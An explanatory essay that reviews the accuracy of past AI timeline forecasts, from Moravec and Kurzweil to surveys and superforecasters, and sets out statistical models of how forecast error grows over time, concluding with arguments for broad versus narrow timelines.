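Moravec was less accurate about what the hardware would do. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster machines. By his 1988 estimate, a few supercomputers had matched the brain by the early 2000s, yet nobody knew how to make them think. He replied, correctly, that robotics researchers couldn't use those machines. But his estimate also left out the computation needed to train a mind and covered only what was needed to run one. A machine performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 160,000 years to repeat the training of Grok 4.

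Moravec also knew that cheaper computing doesn't always give AI researchers faster machines. Between 1960 and 1990, their machines stayed at about a million operations a second, because spending per machine fell as fast as the price of computing. In Moravec and Hanson (1998), a published exchange, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether, on Moravec's theory, one could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Since 2012, companies have come close to trying the first part, giving supercomputers to a few researchers.

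Kurzweil may be right about what computers would be able to do, even though he was wrong about the hardware. In 2005 he predicted that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge can't tell a machine from a person in conversation. Chatbots already pass short versions. His bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, described in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, is on a stricter version and runs until 2029. Kurzweil knew that hardware alone was not enough, but he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Instead, developers trained networks on text, using many thousands of chips rather than a $1,000 computer.

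### Kurzweil's score after ten and 20 years

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contains enough dated predictions to calculate a success rate. Armstrong and colleagues split those for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers to judge. Predictions counted as true if they had come true by 2011, because Kurzweil's ten-year horizon was clearly a round number. Of 531 judgments, 27% were "true" and 15% "weakly true", a success rate of 42%. Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned put his success rate at 94% (102 of 108) and 86% (127 of 147), which suggests that forecasters shouldn't grade their own predictions.

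In a later test, 34 volunteers assessed 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Slashdot reports that they judged 12% true and another 12% weakly true. That is a success rate of 24%, down from 42% for the predictions that looked half as far ahead. The two sets of predictions differ, and many of the failures concerned virtual reality. Some of the other failures were early rather than wrong. Kurzweil had expected software teachers to do most teaching by 2019, and Future and Cosmos objected that nobody could download a history teacher and talk to it. Chatbots made that possible within about four years, although human teachers still do most of the teaching.

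### Shane Legg's forecast for the late 2020s

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, published a forecast for human-level AGI on the last day of 2011, and the dates he predicted are only now arriving. He used a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. If the distribution starts from when he wrote the forecast, its median is about 2027 and there is a 10% chance of a date after 2036.

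He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, meaning one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. Nothing in 2019 fitted that description. DeepMind's Gato came closer in 2022, when it captioned images, held simple conversations, played video games and controlled a robot arm. This prediction was therefore probably two or three years early.

Legg has kept his date but now defines the milestone more carefully. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can. Full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. If "human-level" meant full AGI in 2011, his forecast is now a few years later than it was. After 15 years, it still looks very good compared with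 Simon's or Good's.

### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

Some evidence supports the old joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, took 95 dated predictions made since 1950 and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. They found no support for the theory that forecasters pick a date just before their own death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

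Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions look just like amateurs', rests on a mistake. Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) found that the spreadsheet column they used to identify experts recorded how people had arrived at a prediction. Moravec and Kurzweil appeared in both groups. When people were sorted correctly, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. AGI researchers seem to expect AGI sooner than others do, possibly because people who expect it soon choose to work on it.

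The predictions aren't independent either. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a similar collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed for one series in 2011 and 2012.

Tallies of failed AI forecasts also make forecasters look more optimistic than they are. Human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so researchers could only score predictions whose dates had passed, and all of those were too early. A forecast of 2090 might be just as wrong by being too late, but nobody can count it as a failure until human-level AI arrives.

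### Why "5 to 10% of the way" misled

Hanson tried to avoid asking for dates. Over several years, he informally asked AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their own subfield had moved toward human-level ability in the past 20 years. Typical answers were 5% to 10%, as Bergal, in *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, recounts. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take between

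20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years and 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years

The method is appealing because people know their own past better than the future. But the pace of progress wasn't constant, because much of the period came before deep learning took off in 2012. Suppose a field covers 7.5% of the distance in 20 years. The rest would take about 250 years at the same pace, but only 21 years if the pace rose by 20% a year from then on.

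Bergal reports that when AI Impacts later asked a similar question, the answers implied about 36 years for researchers of all experience levels, but about 140 years for those with at least 20 years in the field. Respondents often said that progress had sped up recently, and longer careers include more of the slow years. The estimates are also subjective, since nobody can measure what percentage of the way to human-level vision or language a field has come. Human-level AI has not arrived by every definition, so Hanson's figure isn't strictly refuted, but several subfields have covered far more than another 5% since then.

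### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Forecasts this far ahead can be accurate. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, two US Army researchers, scored predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and found them quite accurate overall. Predictions about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other physical effects. This fits the record in AI, where machines have mastered desk work sooner than manual work.

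Political forecasts are less encouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and several colleagues scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead. They chose slow-changing subjects to give the experts a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

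Muehlhauser reviewed the wider evidence in 2019 and concluded that we know very little about how accurate long-range forecasts are. Most old forecasts are too vague to score and include no probabilities. Even a high score may only mean that the forecaster made safe predictions. If someone predicts 20 things that nearly everyone expects and gets 18 right, we learn little about how they would do on a question like AGI.

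### Forecasts that were too slow

Some of researchers' long-range forecasts about AI in mathematics predicted progress too late. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey instead of the expected 29 or so. Todd reports that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

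In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, as an example of something whose timing nobody could predict. They thought people could predict steady work fairly well but not insights. AI seems to have made some insights depend more on steady work, because a system can try a huge number of approaches and a computer can check the results.

Shortly before the survey, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 2%. It rose to about 40% a year later and 94% by September 2026. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, had expected 32% by the end of 2026 and gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. He now thinks he misjudged how test scores grow. Near the bottom of the scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%.

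Superforecasters did worse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. That miss alone could be bad luck, but they underestimated AI on other tests too.

Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the same superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", with a 90% range starting in 2035. This milestone requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn one old video game. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions with short deadlines, and Hadshar notes that nobody has tested their accuracy this far ahead. For distant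 questions, the tournament rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers, because nobody would know the correct answers in time.

Machine learning researchers have also underestimated progress, sometimes in self-supervised learning. In 2015, Alex Irpan gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, expecting data labeling to hold progress back. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, moved the 50% date to 2045, partly because learning without labels had improved much faster than he expected. He also thought he had overlooked improvements in research tools, which can multiply. If ten parts of the research process each get 1.26 times better, the combined gain is about tenfold. He kept his 90% date at 2070.

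### How well did people predict 2025 and 2026?

Forecasts for a single year have been much more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, predicted AI's progress in 2025.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
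| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated progress on software repairs and how worried the public would be, but revenue was almost double their forecast. Many had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, while revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. They underestimated revenue even though they were an unusually optimistic group, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

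Some forecasts for 2026 overestimated the pace of AI progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is among the most accurate in Todd's comparison, but events have moved at only 70% to 90% of its pace. It underestimated revenue, though, forecasting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

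The heads of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months. In March 2025, for example, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, AI was writing over 80% of the code at Anthropic.

We can't tell whose forecast for 2050 to trust from their accuracy over one year. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later predicted the year's results about equally well. They disagreed less about how fast test scores would rise than about how much those scores matter, which a year of results could not resolve.

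## How wide should the range of outcomes be?

Old forecasts were often wrong by decades, but their record doesn't show how fast errors grow as forecasts look further ahead. For forecasts that extend a steady trend, *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives a formula for how errors grow and tests it against the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer.

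### How error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond work with the logarithm of cost, because a technology that improves by the same percentage every year then follows a straight line. Their model is a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change. The shocks are random, and σ is their typical size (the standard deviation). Shocks are permanent in this model because each year starts where the last one ended.

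Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m years of data and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the error in the logarithm is then about

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. Each year adds one more, with variance σ², and even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly couldn't avoid them. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift. The drift estimate is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is σ²/m. The forecaster repeats the same error in each of the τ years, which multiplies that variance by τ². For forecasts more than m years ahead, this second term is the larger one.

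With 15 years of data and σ = 0.3, the variance at 20 years is 0.09 × (20 + 400/15), or 4.2, so the standard deviation is 2.05. About 95% of outcomes fall within 1.96 standard deviations, and e^(1.96 × 2.05) is about 56, so that range runs from about 1/56 of the forecast to 56 times the forecast. The last column of the table allows for shocks that tend to come in runs.

| Years ahead | From future shocks (τ) | From misjudged drift (τ²/m) | 95% range, either way | With correlated shocks |
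|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 4.6 times | 7.3 times |
| 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 11 times | 25 times |
| 20 | 20 | 27 | 56 times | 230 times |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 265 times | 1,900 times |

A σ of 0.3 is realistic for computer hardware. Farmer and Lafond measured 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard drives and 0.38 for memory chips. Technologies that improve faster also tend to have a higher σ. It was 0.15 for solar panels and 0.83 for DNA sequencing.

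If computing power per dollar keeps growing at its average rate of 1.5-fold a year, the central forecast is a gain of about 3,300-fold over 20 years. The simple formula gives a 95% range of 60-fold to 185,000-fold, so a forecaster could be confident of a large improvement without knowing how large.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past years, each using only the five yearly changes before the forecast and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so they cancel out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond matched the errors by letting 63% of each year's random disturbance carry over into the next year. This hardly matters one year ahead, but at 30 years it widens the range in the example from a factor of 265 to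 a factor of 1,900.

The test probably makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. The test also covers only costs, while AI forecasts concern capabilities. An Oxford program described on Oxford Martin School's *Doyne Farmer* page plans to study how AI's capabilities improve.

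### When the trend itself changes

The formula accounts for errors in estimating the drift but assumes that the drift itself stays constant. The drift did change for some of the 53 technologies, and the test includes the resulting forecast errors, but it covers only 20 years.

The formula relies on past prices, which can't reflect a limit that chips haven't reached. In the "fading hardware" case, computing power per dollar improves only about 100-fold by 2056, compared with 190,000-fold if the present trend continues. Even with correlated shocks, the formula puts the chance of a result that low at only about 1 in 40. But today's transistors will probably reach their energy limits before then, so the case is quite plausible unless a new kind of hardware replaces them.

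Genewein and colleagues put the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, but they warn that the true rate could be well above or below this because the uncertainties about hardware, spending and algorithms multiply together. If the rate were fivefold or 20-fold, a forecast for 20 years ahead would be too high or too low by a factor of about a million.

Comparing two forecasting models is a limited check on their accuracy, because both can make the same error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested a version of Moore's law, in which costs fall with time, against Wright's law, in which they fall as total production grows. When one method predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. AI forecasts that use the same compute data can easily agree and still be wrong.

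### What no formula captures

Even if we could forecast compute perfectly, we would still be unsure how capable deep learning will become, because nobody knows whether ability will keep pace with effective compute or grow far more slowly.

A test can also stop being a useful measure of ability. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but many later models clustered in the high 80s, so their scores barely distinguished them. When one of the answer options was hidden, GPT-4 could also guess it 57% of the time, which suggests that some of the test had leaked into its training data. A forecast of the MMLU score in 2050 would probably be accurate, but it wouldn't tell us how capable models will be.

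Combining many tests doesn't fully solve this. Sarma's group points out that a system outperforming people in 80% of fields might be very close to general human-level ability or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

People also react to forecasts, which the random walk doesn't account for. Chipmakers built their plans around Moore's law, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to lose if they fell behind the curve. Forecasts of powerful AI may likewise attract the money that makes them come true. They may also frighten governments into limiting development, or lead to a bust if investors expect too much too soon.

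### One median, three futures

Forecasters can handle some of this uncertainty by giving each plausible story a probability and adding up the results. Suppose one of them considers three stories about when some milestone will arrive, and spreads the probability evenly over the years in each:

| Scenario | Probability | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: AI takes over its own research | 35% | 2028 to 2033 |
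| Middle: current methods succeed after a slowdown | 15% | 2036 to 2046 |
| Slow: an important idea is missing | 50% | 2046 to 2096 |

The fast and middle scenarios together have a 50% chance, so the median is 2046, when the middle scenario ends and the slow one begins. The chance that the milestone arrives within three years of the median is only 7.5%, compared with 35% for the five years from 2028.

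The median also depends heavily on the weights. Moving ten percentage points from the slow scenario to the fast one lowers the median to 2039, and moving ten points the other way raises it to 2054. If the milestone hasn't arrived by 2036, the fast scenario is ruled out and the median rises to about 2063. None of these changes requires new evidence about how the middle or slow scenario would unfold.

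### The case for broad timelines

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of years rather than hold either "short" or "long" timelines. His forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

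He gives two reasons. First, well-informed experts from different fields disagree, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that almost all the others are wrong. Second, the experts' own ranges are much wider than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for predicting early dates, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

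Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On that forecast, a plan built only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord's own forecast is wider, with about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, a median of 2038, and an 80% range from three to 100 years, or roughly 2029 to 2126.

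Sarma and colleagues find that different definitions explain only part of the disagreement among experts. People with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. This strengthens the case for a broad range, but a broad range can still be a poor one. Spreading probability evenly over the century, for example, could ignore strong evidence about the next few years. Ord's distribution avoids this problem because it rises to an early peak and then has a long tail.

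### The case for a narrower range

Some forecasters think the evidence already supports a narrower range. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter says that deferring to other experts would widen this range slightly but also add probability to very early dates. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project gives a range of two to ten years for the AI it expects to bring a profound jump in capabilities.

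A narrow range can make sense when a milestone is close. In the worked example, the error after five years is less than a factor of five. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fivefold error shifts a date by about eight months. Forecasters can also now measure how well AI performs long tasks and how much it speeds up research, instead of inferring everything from brains and chips.

But recent experience suggests that even well-informed forecasters make their ranges too narrow. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that better modeling and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". By November they had inferred a speedup in AI research that had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's settings. Progress was faster than expected, so this error supports earlier dates as well as wider ranges.

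In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, one of the forecasters expects another year of evidence to narrow the range on average. But the range could widen if progress is slower than expected, because the probability would shift to later years, when compute will probably grow more slowly.

A narrow range for a milestone in the next few years also leaves the 2050s very uncertain. Another reply to Ord lists the AI Futures forecasts for superintelligence, in which the 10% and 90% dates were 168 years apart for Kokotajlo (2027 to 2195) and 137 years apart for Eli Lifland (2028 to 2165). If AI does automate its own research by 2028, a forecast for 2050 has to cover 22 years of unprecedented development.

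### Long-range statements that hold up better

We can sometimes put bounds on an outcome that we can't forecast precisely. Farmer and Lafond give the example of coal power. Fuel makes up about 40% of its cost, and the price of coal has shown no long-term decline. If that continues, the cost of coal power can't fall below about 40% of today's level unless plants burn coal more efficiently. Even doubling their efficiency, which would be a very large improvement, would only halve the cost of fuel.

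The most useful lower bound for AI is that existing abilities should become cheap. Genewein and colleagues consider this likely even if their estimates are off by some orders of magnitude or the trends last only five more years. If the cost of running a fixed system fell fourfold a year for five years and then stopped falling, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million. The main exceptions are contests such as cyberdefense, where an older system may be useless against newer attackers. The size of the world economy sets an upper bound, since spending on chips can't exceed it.

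Conditional forecasts avoid having to predict everything at once. Whitfill and colleagues could be right that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons, even if nobody knows whether compute growth will slow. Sarma's group wants more such forecasts, including how the dates would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. They also suggest deciding in advance which events should make people abandon a slow scenario, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's closest published measure, that share was 26% in August 2026.

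Forecasts of which of two technologies will be ahead can even become more certain further into the future. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar panels that costs a third as much as they do in 2013 but never gets cheaper on average. Solar prices fall about 10% a year, so solar is expected to become cheaper than the rival after about 11 years. If the rival's price stayed exactly constant, their formula would give solar a 50% chance of being cheaper after 11 years, 78% after 20 and 89% after 30. Meanwhile, the forecast of the solar price becomes less certain, and by year 30 it could be wrong by a factor of about 20 either way.

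The best-supported ordering is that AI will master tasks with quick, automatic checks before tasks without them, and most desk work before skilled manual work. One known reason is that systems can easily practice on checkable tasks. Orderings based only on how hard a task seems to people are less reliable. In 2023, researchers expected machines to fold laundry long before they solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, but AI had solved one by September 2026, when household robots were still largely a research project. Other orderings follow from definitions. For example, AI that can do every job can't arrive before AI that can do every desk job.
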